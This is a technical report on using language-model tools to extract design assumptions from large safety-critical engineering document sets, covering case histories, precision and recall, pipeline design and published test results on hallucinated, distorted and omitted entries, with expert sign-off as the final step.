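# Using AI to review engineering documents in safety-critical projects: spot checks, hallucination and expert sign-off

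## Why projects search their documents for assumptions, and how an AI search can fail

In engineering, an assumption is something that a design or safety analysis takes to be true without proving it. The height of a flood wall, for example, depends on an assumed maximum flood level, and an emergency procedure may assume that an operator will act within ten minutes. A large project depends on thousands of assumptions scattered through its design documents, and the people responsible for its safety need to know what they are. Finding them by hand is slow, so engineering firms and plant operators have begun to use AI tools that search technical documents and extract the statements an engineer needs. This can save weeks of reading, but the resulting list may include assumptions that nobody made and omit some that the plant depends on.

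### What engineers assume, and what depends on it

Assumptions can concern the environment, other equipment or people. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the hazard-analysis method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), illustrate all three with TCAS, the cockpit system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them how to avoid it. Its designers relied on reasonable assumptions that they could not make true by themselves. They assumed that air traffic would reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, by 1990 and would not exceed that density for the next 20 years. They assumed that every other aircraft would carry a working transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude, because TCAS cannot display an aircraft without one. They also assumed that pilots would follow TCAS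 when its instruction conflicted with that of an air traffic controller.

The assumption about pilots failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when two aircraft collided. The designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train their pilots to obey TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instructions. According to Leveson and Thomas, the Swiss control centre had for some time been using fewer controllers at night, and the airline's training had long departed from what the designers assumed. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking these assumptions, or whoever was responsible was not doing so.

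Assumptions matter to a regulator or a client because the safety case can depend on them. A safety case is the documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a safety case might claim that a plant's backup generators will survive a flood. The evidence is a drawing that shows them six metres above sea level, and the argument is that no flood reaches six metres. That flood limit is an assumption, perhaps taken from a hydrology report that the generators' designers never read. If it is false, the claim fails even if the drawing is accurate. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* reproduces the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the 2011 tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was significantly higher than the original designers had assumed.

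An assumption can also determine how safe a design has to be. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, describes such a case on the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a function called MCAS that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and counter it immediately. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the grade determined which requirements the equipment, procedures and training had to meet. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but reproduced only the nose-down movement, without the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same faulty sensor would set off. In the two crashes, which killed 346 people, the crews faced all of these together and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

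Projects try to track their assumptions in an assumptions register, a controlled list that gives each assumption a source, an owner and a status. Leveson and Thomas would add a plan for each warning sign that an assumption is failing, setting out how and when somebody will check for it and what they will do if the assumption turns out to be false. They want this plan because they think many accidents begin with a false assumption rather than a broken part. The designers may have been wrong from the start, people may build or run the system differently from how the designers expected, or conditions may change around a system that was once safe. In the 1970s, engineers at one chemical company judged a catalyst to be inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over many years, and two explosions followed at the company's plants. The designers of the company's next plant still treated the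 catalyst as inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

### Ariane 5 and the ways an assumption gets lost

The best-documented case is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the units that measure the rocket's attitude and motion, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted certain 64-bit numbers into 16-bit integers, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large margin. One of the three was related to horizontal velocity. The reasoning held for it on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number overflowed during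 a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. The overflow shut down the backup unit and, a moment later, the active unit, which ran identical software.

Nobody had hidden the assumption. Project partners had agreed it at several contractual levels. The Board found no justification for it in the source code, however, and concluded that the sheer amount of documentation had left it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so there was no figure against which a reader could have compared the old limit. Among the Board's recommendations was that the project identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software and its justification documents. (An implicit assumption is one that the design depends on but no document states.)

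Volume alone would make such assumptions hard to find. The certification application for a small reactor designed by NuScale, an American company, ran to nearly 12,000 pages and took more than 800 people eight years. With that many authors, the person who relies on an assumption is often not the person who made it. The documents also keep changing. NuScale first submitted the application to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, at the end of 2016, and the NRC's *Design Certification Application Review for the NuScale US600 Design* (2019) records Revision 3 in August 2019. In its review of lessons from the project, the NRC counted design changes during licensing among the most significant challenges. For example, a team might replace a pump in one revision while a heat calculation in another volume still assumes the old one.

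Design documents can go missing over a plant's life. The NRC recounts that around 1990, American nuclear operators were running programmes to identify missing design documents and recreate selected ones. The IAEA attributes such losses mainly to inadequate configuration control, meaning weak control over which version of the design and its documents is current, and warns that reconstruction can be costly and slow. Corrections to assumptions can also get lost. Years before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal flight, engineers had tested and disproved the assumption that its O-ring seals would not fail together. According to Leveson and Thomas, nobody recorded the change in the database at the centre where the launch decision was made.

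### From keyword search to language models

Researchers who study assumptions have mostly collected them by hand. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Identification and Extraction of Assumptions on GitHub*, describe an earlier study that took 3,084 assumptions from the comments in more than 50,000 software files. They attribute the small size of most such collections to the effort of manual work. Their own tool first searches for eight forms of the word "assume", which finds only assumptions that are labelled as such. It misses sentences like "The system will not crash under heavy load", which state an assumption without using any of the eight forms. To find these, they trained a classifier on 35,855 hand-labelled examples and left human experts to confirm what it flagged.

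The newer tools use a language model, an AI system trained on an enormous body of writing to predict likely continuations of text. When an engineer supplies a page of a design report and asks for the assumptions on it, the model builds its answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the page, the request and the answer so far. This method handles the sentence about heavy load well because it does not depend on a telltale word. But the basic procedure does not include checking the finished answer against the page. The likely sentence is usually accurate, but an inaccurate one reads just as smoothly.

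Engineers in the nuclear industry already use such tools, though mostly for related tasks. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon offered a document-search assistant to the whole US nuclear fleet in August 2026, after a six-month pilot whose users included the operator of 21 reactors. The engineering firm AtkinsRéalis uses language models to find evidence for the claims in a safety case. In an interview with Powell, *How AI and ontology are transforming defence*, its staff estimated the time saved at around 20 percent. *Transforming Systems Engineering in Nuclear Projects* describes the work closest to a search for assumptions, in which a specialised model extracted requirements for a plant that makes nuclear fuel. The model cut the time for that step by 88 percent, but the project still found human verification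 essential.

### Three faults in an AI-made list

This report uses an invented project to illustrate the faults and, later, the arithmetic. The project has 12,000 pages of design documents, from which an AI tool has listed 2,000 assumptions, an average of one for every six pages. NuScale's application shows that the page count is realistic. At three minutes a page, one person would need 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, to read the documents once. The tool is meant to save this work, so repeating all of it is not a practical way to check the list.

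Each entry in the list gives an assumption in the tool's words and cites a passage as its source. A fabricated entry has no support in the project's documents. For example, the list might contain "The diesel fuel tanks hold seven days' supply" and cite a section on ventilation, when no document gives any figure for the tanks. This is a form of hallucination. Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, writing about safety reports for nuclear reactors, warn that language models may produce text that the applicant's own documents do not support. In car engineering, *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* points out that one fabricated dependency between components can set off an expensive and needless design review or mask a real hazard. The seven-day fuel entry would mask a hazard, since a reader who sees it will stop worrying about fuel.

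A distorted entry starts from a real passage and changes its content. Suppose the document reads "Operators will start the standby pump within 30 minutes, provided that two are on shift", and the entry reads "Operators will start the standby pump within 30 minutes". The reference and the number are right, but the entry omits the staffing condition, which a night shift might not meet, much as at Überlingen. A hurried checker who opens the page and sees the pump, the operators and the figure 30 may well approve the entry.

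An omission is an assumption stated in the documents but missing from the list. For example, a note under a table on page 7,212 reads "Cooling water at the intake does not exceed 28 °C", but no entry mentions it. A checker who compared all 2,000 entries with their sources could catch every fabrication and distortion but would still miss this assumption. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the documents, or from knowledge of the plant, and look for assumptions that should be on the list but aren't.

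### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a list of assumptions is. Precision is the share of the list's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the documents' assumptions that the list includes.

Precision = correct entries ÷ all entries in the list

Recall = assumptions correctly listed ÷ all assumptions stated in the documents

Suppose, for illustration, that the documents state 2,500 assumptions and that, of the 2,000 entries in the list, 1,900 are correct and all different, 60 are distorted and 40 are fabricated. Precision is then 1,900 ÷ 2,000, or 95 percent, and recall is 1,900 ÷ 2,500, or 76 percent. Of the 600 assumptions that the list doesn't give correctly, 60 appear in distorted form and 540 are missing. Someone who checks only the entries would therefore find few errors, even though the list lacks more than a fifth of the assumptions.

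Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. A tool that listed every sentence in the 12,000 pages would miss almost nothing, but its list would be useless. If it listed only sentences beginning "We assume that", it would make few errors but miss most of what matters. Recall is also much harder to establish, because no real project knows its denominator, the 2,500 in this example. That figure leaves out implicit assumptions entirely, and these may be numerous. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that engineers frequently do not document their intentions in early product design. Both measures also count every assumption equally, even though the consequences of a wrong one can differ greatly. On Ariane 5, engineers left three variables unprotected, and one of them led to the loss of the rocket.

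### The order of the work

A review that takes these faults seriously runs in six steps.

1. Prepare the documents. The team settles which documents and which revisions belong in the search, and makes sure that the tool can process their text, tables and drawings.
2. Extract the assumptions. The tool produces its list, with a source for every entry.
3. Check the entries. People compare entries with the passages they cite, looking for fabrication and distortion.
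4. Look for omissions. People search the documents by a route that does not begin from the list.
5. Put the corrected list before a competent engineer, a person with the training, experience and authority to judge the technical matter and answer for the judgement. This engineer decides whether the assumptions are true, which of them matter, and what the safety case may rest on them.
6. Obtain sign-off, a named person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for the result.

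## Preparing the documents and producing the list

An AI tool can list only the assumptions in the text it receives, so the quality of the list depends heavily on how people prepare its input. They must choose the documents, define what counts as an assumption, turn scans and drawings into text, and divide that text into pieces that a language model can read closely. The tool then extracts the assumptions, merges repeats and gives each entry a source. An assumption can be lost at any of these stages, and a checker can trace the loss only if the team has kept a record of each stage.

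### Fixing the documents and their revisions

The team starts by listing the documents to search, with the revision and status of each. Leaving out a document loses every assumption that appears only there, and including the wrong one can let in a false assumption. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates* (Mapes, Giraud and colleagues, 2025) describes a question-answering tool built on 20 documents, totalling 6,662 pages, about one American plant. When asked for the design pressure of the containment, the structure that holds in steam and radioactive material after an accident, the tool answered 55 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The plant's own safety report gives 54. The tool took its answer from a generic document, where square brackets probably marked the number as a placeholder for each plant to replace. The researchers had included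 the generic document because it holds facts that the others lack.

Labelling each document's status is a better remedy. Mandelli and colleagues do this for about 140 documents on a research reactor, marking each as active, superseded or reference. Their tool uses a superseded version only when the active documents don't provide enough evidence. In an assumptions list, anything taken from a superseded version needs a visible label, because the design may have changed since. Mandelli and colleagues also give each piece of text a content hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. With the document list and the hashes, a checker can confirm months later that they have the same text the tool processed. The document list should also name the documents the team left out and explain why.

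### Deciding what counts as an assumption

People disagree about what an assumption is. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), a study of assumptions in machine learning, found that practitioners usually record them implicitly and without structure, and that interpreting them is inherently subjective. A model that receives only the instruction "list the assumptions" has to settle the matter for itself, and may settle it differently from page to page. The team therefore writes a definition with examples and non-examples. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, recommend stating exclusions outright, because models tend to add items that are related to the task but not part of it. For the 12,000-page example project, the instructions might include these cases:

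| Passage | List it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooling water at the intake does not exceed 28 °C" | Yes | The design relies on this without proving it there |
| "The heat calculation uses a pump flow of 40 litres per second" | Yes | The calculation takes the flow as given |
| "The pump shall deliver 40 litres per second" | No | This is a requirement, which somebody must meet and verify |
| "The pump delivered 43 litres per second in the March test" | No | This is a test result |

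Implicit assumptions that a language model suggests belong in a separate list, labelled as suggestions. They can be valuable, but no passage states them, so in a list of stated assumptions they would look just like fabricated entries. *HiddenLens* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to state the assumption behind vague wording in software requirements and what could fail if that assumption is wrong. An analyst then confirms how to resolve it.

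A short trial shows whether the definition works. Two engineers apply it separately to the same pages and compare results. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading, because most sentences contain no assumption and the engineers will agree on those under almost any definition. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

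Suppose the engineers review 200 sentences. Both call 20 of them assumptions, both reject 160, and they differ over the other 20, so they agree on 90 percent. If one called 32 sentences assumptions and the other 28, chance alone would make them agree on about 74 percent, and kappa is 0.61. Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues describe a similar exercise at the German Aerospace Center in *Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs*, in which a person and a model labelled requirements as ambiguous or clear. If kappa fell below 0.60, they would stop, work through 10 to 20 hard cases and refine the instructions. The two engineers would only just pass that test. The team should keep the definition, its version number and the trial results, since a checker can't call an entry wrong without knowing what the tool was supposed to find.

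### Converting scans, tables and drawings

Many older design documents exist only as scans, and character-recognition software can read 28 as 23 or lose a minus sign. The language model then copies the wrong number. If the software runs a table's cells together, a value loses its column heading or the footnote that limits it. Mandelli and colleagues store each table as a structured record with its headings, rows, caption and page number.

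Converting a document to text can remove its drawings. In *RADIANT-LLM*, Ndum, Tao and colleagues (2026) show a page on which a converter designed for text and equations left a blank in place of the figure. For their nuclear document assistant, they added a model that describes each figure in words, and tested several models in this role with 15 questions about three technical pages. The answers contained 99 percent of the facts they needed from the figures when GPT-5.2 wrote the descriptions, but only 18 percent with the older GPT-4o. Some models also invented dimensions. GPT-5.1 gave heights of 2 and 4 feet for a figure with labels of 10 feet and 6 feet.

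GPT-4o improved from 18 to 74 percent when it answered from descriptions that GPT-5.2 had written. Three pages are too few to predict an error rate for piping diagrams, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Still, the result suggests using the best available model to convert the pages, even if a cheaper one does the later work.

The model describes drawings in its own words, so any entry based on such a description needs a label, and the checker needs to see the drawing itself. The team should keep an image of every page and a list of the pages that yielded little or no text. Some of those pages will be blank, but others will contain drawings that the text extraction missed.

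### Splitting the text

Ben Slimene and colleagues first gave a model whole documents, but processing became slow and expensive, and the model hallucinated more as the input grew. Most tools therefore split the text into pieces, but a cut in the wrong place can separate a number from its condition. If the cut falls just before the standby pump's staffing condition, for example, the tool may produce a distorted entry even though it read both pieces correctly. Splitting at headings, as Mandelli and colleagues do, keeps most paragraphs whole. Other tools repeat a little text on both sides of each cut. Neither method helps when "normal operation" is defined on page 3 and used on page 300, so it is worth supplying the project's glossary with every piece.

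The software should number the pieces and log whether the model found assumptions in each one, found none, or failed to return an answer. A count can then confirm that the pieces cover every line of the converted text.

### Retrieval or reading every page

Many document tools rely on retrieval, in which software finds the passages that seem most relevant to a question and gives only those to the language model. The software typically converts the question and each piece of text into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the pieces closest to the question. Mandelli and colleagues give an example in which a query about "primary coolant pressure" can find a passage on "reactor coolant system operating conditions" even though the wording differs. Retrieval works well when the answer is in one or two places.

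Retrieval works badly for a complete list. A note about cooling water resembles other text about cooling water, but barely resembles the request "list all assumptions". Suppose the 12,000 pages make 24,000 pieces and the tool retrieves 20 for each question. A hundred different questions would reach at most 2,000 pieces, a twelfth of the total. The model would never see the rest, and a reader couldn't tell this from the finished list. Chen and Fleming attribute the problem to retrieval optimising for relevance rather than coverage. Retrieving more pieces helps, but soon defeats the purpose of retrieval. Tightening the filter makes things worse. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, found that the strictest setting they tried left out a building's wind and snow loads.

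Mapes and colleagues recorded a case of a skipped page when they asked a model whether the containment spray system keeps the pressure below its design value. The plant's safety report has a page confirming that it does, but the search missed that page and returned irrelevant text. The model still answered fluently, from what it had learned in training and without a valid source. The model was small and older, but a better one would not have received the page either. An AI agent that runs many searches by itself would reach more of the text, but without a log nobody could tell which pieces it had never opened.

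The alternative to retrieval is to give the model every piece in turn, with the same instructions. Bourdon, Rodriguez and colleagues used this method in *Transforming Systems Engineering in Nuclear Projects with Generative AI* to extract requirements for the nuclear fuel plant. Their model classified each segment of a report by whether it contained a requirement, and an engineer then accepted or rejected each proposal. This takes more computing than retrieval, but engineers can check the log to confirm that no page was skipped, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the list is supposed to be complete. Retrieval becomes useful again once the list exists, for instance to find every other document that mentions a 28 °C limit. Reading piece by piece still can't find an assumption that emerges only when someone compares two documents.

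### Asking several times, then filtering

A model can also read a passage and still fail to list what is in it. Chen and Fleming measured this with 100 patents that describe engineered systems. They asked four models, all now well behind the best, to list control components such as sensors and actuators. Their method, EVE, separates three jobs:

1. **Extraction.** Up to four differently worded queries each ask for the complete list, and software pools the answers.
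2. **Validation.** Further queries check each candidate against the document and vote on whether to keep it. They also merge different names for the same component.
3. **Enumeration.** A program combines the surviving components with four ways in which control can go wrong, such as a command that comes at the wrong time.

The table gives the average results. The last column shows what the recall would be if each query missed components independently, at the same rate as the first query.

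| Stage | Precision | Recall | Recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extraction query | 57% | 66% | 66% |
| Two | 33% | 88% | 88% |
| Three | 22% | 91% | 96% |
| Four | 17% | 92% | 99% |
| Four, then four validation queries | 74% | 81% | – |

The second query found about as many new components as expected if the queries' misses were independent. The third and fourth found far fewer than expected, presumably because some components are hard to spot no matter how the question is worded. If each query independently missed 34.4 percent of the components, all four together would miss 0.344⁴, or 1.4 percent, but they missed 8 percent. More repetition would probably add little, so finding the remaining components requires a different kind of search.

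Validation removed most of the clutter, but it also rejected nearly 12 percent of the true components that extraction had found. The team should therefore keep the rejected candidates so that a checker can look through them for real assumptions.

Enumeration raised the average number of hazard scenarios from 4 to 111 per patent. For a system with three sensors, one controller and three actuators, the program generates 4 × (3 + 1×3 + 3×1×3) = 60 scenarios. The list of scenarios is complete only if the list of components is complete. If extraction misses one sensor, the program leaves out 12 of the 60 scenarios.

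I expect the pattern to carry over to assumptions better than the percentages. The task is probably harder for assumptions, because components have names, while an assumption is a whole statement whose boundaries people dispute. But today's models may do considerably better. Assumptions are not combinations of parts, so they can't be enumerated in exactly the same way. A program can still go through every plant system and prompt the model separately for assumptions about the environment, other equipment and people, so that the program determines when the list is finished.

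### Rewording or selecting lines

Once the model has found an assumption, it can either reword it or select the lines that state it. Rewording produces short, readable entries and can combine a number from a table with a condition from a paragraph, but the model may change the number or drop the condition. With line selection, software numbers every line of the text, the model returns only line numbers, and software copies those lines into the entry. Every word in the entry therefore comes from the converted text. The model can still select an irrelevant line, or select the line about the standby pump but omit the next one about staffing. Showing the neighbouring lines beside each entry makes such an omission easier to notice.

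*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested line selection on hospital guidelines, comparing it with a prompt that told the model to copy the relevant sentences word for word. The main test used 96 acute-care questions, with guidelines that averaged 73 lines. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, line selection recovered 95 percent of the medical terms in the reference answers, against 85 percent for copying. It also included more irrelevant material, with a precision of 56 percent against 80 percent for copying, and its answers averaged 109 words instead of 45.

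Three clinicians then judged the answers against the guidelines. With line selection, they found no major omissions, minor omissions in 8 percent of answers, and unnecessary additions in 29 percent. With a prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, they found major omissions in 17 percent of answers, which suggests that asking for brevity is risky when completeness matters.

The line numbers may not be the only reason line selection did better. In the line-selection prompt, Ive and colleagues asked for as many relevant lines as possible and told the model to include a line when unsure, whereas in the copying prompt they asked for the minimum. The reference answers in this test also consisted of selected guideline lines, which may also have helped. Line selection protects against invented wording by design, but Ive and colleagues did not test free rewording on its own, so their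 results don't show how many distortions line selection prevents.

Line selection's advantage also shrank in longer documents. On national guidelines that averaged 881 lines, line selection and copying both recovered about 90 percent of the terms with one model and about 85 percent with another. When software first narrowed each guideline to about 800 words, line selection again had the highest recall, which is a reason to give the model short pieces of text. The study covered no tables or flowcharts, and its questions were specific, such as which blood tests to order. Finding every assumption in a document is a more open-ended task. Even in the hospital setting, 96 answers would be too few to rule out major omissions.

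For each entry in an assumptions list, the software can store the copied lines in one field and a short reworded statement in another. Engineers work with the statement, and the checker compares it with the copied lines.

### Letting a model write the rules

The model need not read every page of a document with a regular layout. Ben Slimene and colleagues use software to take a small sample of each document, including its table of contents, a few typical pages and anything that looks like a requirement number. A language model uses this sample to write search patterns, for example a project code followed by five digits and a sentence containing "shall". Ordinary software then applies the patterns to the whole document. Analysts review the early output and correct errors. The same document always gives the same result, and correcting a pattern fixes every case it affects.

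The researchers tested the software on 225 requirements in six documents, which they wrote for an imaginary space mission because real ones are often confidential. It extracted 218 correctly and missed 7, or 3.1 percent. That rate comes from tidy documents written for the test, and the result applies least well to assumptions, which rarely have a number or a signal word like "shall". The method would suit a numbered table of assumptions at the front of a calculation, but it would probably miss an unnumbered note under another table.

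### Merging duplicates and recording sources

The same assumption often appears in several documents, so the list will contain duplicates, and these are hard to merge. Chen and Fleming found that models given only two names tend to classify them as different things, even when both refer to one device, as with "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor". The models did better when they also had the document. Merging too freely is worse than leaving duplicates, because it can hide a conflict. If one report assumes that operators start the standby pump within 30 minutes and another assumes 20, a merged entry with a single number hides a discrepancy the engineer needs to see. Ben Slimene and colleagues only flag passages with similar meanings and leave the decision to a reviewer. Whoever merges two entries should keep both source locations and both original wordings.

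Software, rather than the language model, should supply the location of each piece of text. In another test by Mapes and colleagues, the model gave the right design pressure but cited Table 6.2-6, which doesn't contain that value, instead of page 6.2-6, where the text had come from. Mandelli and colleagues attach the document name, page and section to each piece of text at the start and keep them attached through every later stage, so the location doesn't depend on the model's memory. The record should give both the printed page number and the PDF page number, since the two often differ.

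A complete entry for the standby pump might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Operators start the standby pump within 30 minutes if two are on shift |
| Copied text | "Operators will start the standby pump within 30 minutes, provided that two are on shift" |
| Location | Cooling system analysis, revision C, printed page 3-17, PDF page 41, lines 212–213 |
| Form of source | Body text, converted from a scan |
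| Also found in | Emergency procedure, revision B, page 14, which gives 20 minutes |
| Extraction record | Piece number, model version, version of the instructions, date |

The extraction record matters because a second run can produce a different list, even with the same model and instructions. The team should archive the original output before anyone edits it, so that a checker can tell the tool's errors from those that people introduced later.

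## What tests have found: invented, distorted and missing content

Published tests give only a partial picture of how often AI tools invent, distort or omit assumptions, because most of them test a different task. In extraction tests, such as those on patents and space requirements in the previous section, researchers know what the documents contain and can count what the tool misses. In drafting tests, the tool writes a new chapter, and the experts who judge it notice inventions but rarely count omissions. In reviewing tests, the tool criticises someone else's argument. Some results may also be out of date, because several of these studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the best models have improved greatly since then.

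### Recognising assumptions in software discussions

In *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, Yang, Liang and Ma (2024) tested how well AI models identify assumptions in software developers' writing. They collected 15,354 sentences that programmers had written while developing TensorFlow and Keras, two packages for building AI systems. They sorted the sentences by hand into three classes of equal size: assumptions labelled with a word such as "assume", possible assumptions without such a word, and sentences that state no assumption. They trained one group of models on four-fifths of this collection, called AssuEval, and used the rest as the test. The chat models received no training, only the definitions and sorting rules.

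The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Released | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, trained on AssuEval | 2019 | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 77% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2023 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 62% |
| Best of seven older methods, trained on AssuEval | – | 60% |

The chat models improved by 27 points in about two years, and today's models are several generations newer. Part of the difficulty was telling labelled assumptions from possible ones. When Yang and colleagues ignored that distinction, GPT-3.5's score rose from 62 to 77 percent.

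Some of the models' explanations for their wrong answers included invented details. GPT-3.5 classified an instruction to remove a piece of code as an assumption, falsely claiming that it contained the word "assumes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same kind of mistake with a complaint about false warnings. GPT-3.5 also found no telltale word in a sentence that began "I assume". Searching for the word would have exposed these errors, but a checker who trusted the explanations would have approved them.

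Other supposed errors are debatable. Yang and colleagues labelled the sentence "Maybe an example would be helpful, too" and an error message about input arrays as possible assumptions. Claude rejected both, as an engineer compiling an assumptions register probably would.

ALBERT's 96 percent score calls for caution because a model trained on this collection could score well partly by recognising the style of each source, an advantage the chat models did not have. About 82 percent of the sentences without an assumption came from the notes that programmers attach to code changes, while 79 percent of the possible assumptions came from discussions of proposed changes and 71 percent of the labelled ones came from problem reports.

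The equal class sizes also inflate precision. Suppose a model finds 96 percent of assumptions and wrongly flags 4 percent of other sentences. In a test with equal numbers of both, 96 percent of the sentences it flags are assumptions. But the 12,000 pages of the example project might contain 240,000 sentences, of which only 2,500 state an assumption. The same model would flag 2,400 assumptions and 9,500 other sentences, and its precision would fall to about 20 percent. The test is therefore a poor guide to the share of wrong entries in a real list. The test also left out implicit assumptions.

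### Answering questions about a nuclear plant

A power uprate is permission to run a reactor at higher power, and an application for one draws on thousands of pages about the plant. In a July 2025 study of these applications, Mapes and colleagues tested AI on questions whose answers they already knew from an application by the Farley plant in Alabama. They ran the failed cases on Phi-3-small, a 2024 Microsoft model small enough for an operator to run on its own computers, and sorted the failures into five types.

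The previous section gave examples of three types of failure, in which the search found the wrong document, the model misread the right one, or the model answered from its training instead of the documents. The examples of the other two types, invention and refusal, both involved the abbreviation MSLB, which stands for "main steam line break", a rupture of a pipe that carries steam from the reactor system. The researchers asked whether the containment spray raises or lowers the pressure in such an accident. The model correctly answered that the spray lowers it, but expanded MSLB as "Minor Stationary Leak". In an assumptions list, this error would make one of the plant's most serious accidents look trivial.

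The researchers had told the model not to invent information and to admit when it did not know. When they asked it directly to define MSLB, it replied "I don't know". The plant's safety report contains the abbreviation, but the search had returned irrelevant text. Mapes and colleagues point out that an ordinary text search would have found it. In these two cases, the instruction stopped the model from inventing an answer when the question was about the abbreviation, but not when the abbreviation appeared in passing. An assumptions list consists largely of details mentioned in passing, so a similar instruction offers limited protection there.

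The five types are a useful list of things to look for, but the study gives no failure rate. The researchers picked and reworded questions to demonstrate each type, and small changes in wording could produce a different failure.

### Drafting a safety chapter in Idaho

The most detailed nuclear test here concerns drafting. In a report dated 27 February 2026, Sinha Roy and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describe using AI to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, which describes a nuclear facility as designed, including its hazards and safety systems. The facility was DOME, a test building for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The team assumed it would hold a hypothetical high-temperature gas reactor.

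The team used a pre-release Microsoft tool that retrieves passages from design documents and passes them to several AI agents, which research, write and review the text. The tool ran on GPT-4o because the laboratory's secure government cloud did not yet offer a newer generation. To see how much the older model mattered, the team gave the same prompt for one section, on the facility's major structures, to two chatbots: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released ten days before the report's date.

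The tools differed most clearly on the leakage limit for the containment building, which the design document sets at 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a test pressure of 10 psig. Both chatbots reported this correctly, but the Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that no source document supports. The subject, unit and test pressure were correct, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the sentence. Under the invented limit, a building that leaked 9,000 cubic centimetres per second would wrongly pass the test.

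The team scored each version from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

ChatGPT received full marks for factual correctness even though it never mentioned the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The team deducted points for the omission under technical semantics. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore not enough, because a text can contain no false statements and still omit a safety system. ChatGPT also listed its source documents without linking individual statements to them, so a checker would have had to search each document. Claude cited a document and section for each piece of technical information.

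Even output that scores 5 needs checking. Claude's description of the protection system, which the team quotes as a good example, mentions "2-out-of-4" voting, in which the reactor shuts down if two of four channels detect a problem, but then describes only three channels. The mismatch may come from the design documents, since the reactor was hypothetical and its design incomplete, but an engineer would still have to resolve it.

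The comparison covers one section, and conditions differed among the three models. GPT-4o ran inside the Microsoft tool with its retrieval settings, while the other two ran as chatbots, so the scores reflect the software as well as the models. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect a fairer comparison once the tool has a newer model.

### How retrieval settings changed the draft

The team also varied five retrieval settings in the Microsoft tool, one at a time, and compared the resulting drafts of the same section. The table shows the results for the extreme settings. A token is a word or part of a word.

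| Setting and starting value | Lowest value tried | Highest value tried |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each piece: 1,200 tokens | 300: detail on the reactor building, little on other structures | 2,400: repeated a passage almost word for word |
| Overlap between pieces: 180 tokens | None: did not reliably reach the later structures | 360: repeated its opening |
| Neighbouring pieces added: 1 | None: more generic language | 2: smoother text, with placeholders for missing dimensions |
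| Maximum pieces per document: 4 | 1: read like a standard template | 8: more detail on subsystems, with placeholders such as "[Facility Name]" |
| Minimum relevance: 80% | 20%: plausible features with no clear source | 100%: omitted the wind and snow loads |

The relevance setting is the clearest example of how reducing one fault can increase another. At 20 percent, the draft included decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which many nuclear sites have but which had no clear basis in the project's documents. At 100 percent, the draft stayed closer to its sources but left out real design values. In a search for assumptions, a loose filter would therefore tend to produce fabricated entries and a strict one omissions. A checker needs to know which setting the team used to decide which fault to look for hardest.

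These results are only a rough guide. The team judged the drafts by reading them, without counting errors. They reported repeat runs for only one setting, the number of neighbouring pieces. GPT-4o can write different drafts from the same input, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The best values may also differ for another tool.

### What the experts found, and the 50 percent saving

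Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter the Microsoft tool had written. They found content from other kinds of reactor, including boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, neither of which was a safety feature of this design. They also found a reactor power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum for DOME. One reviewer suspected the tool was generalising from larger gas reactors.

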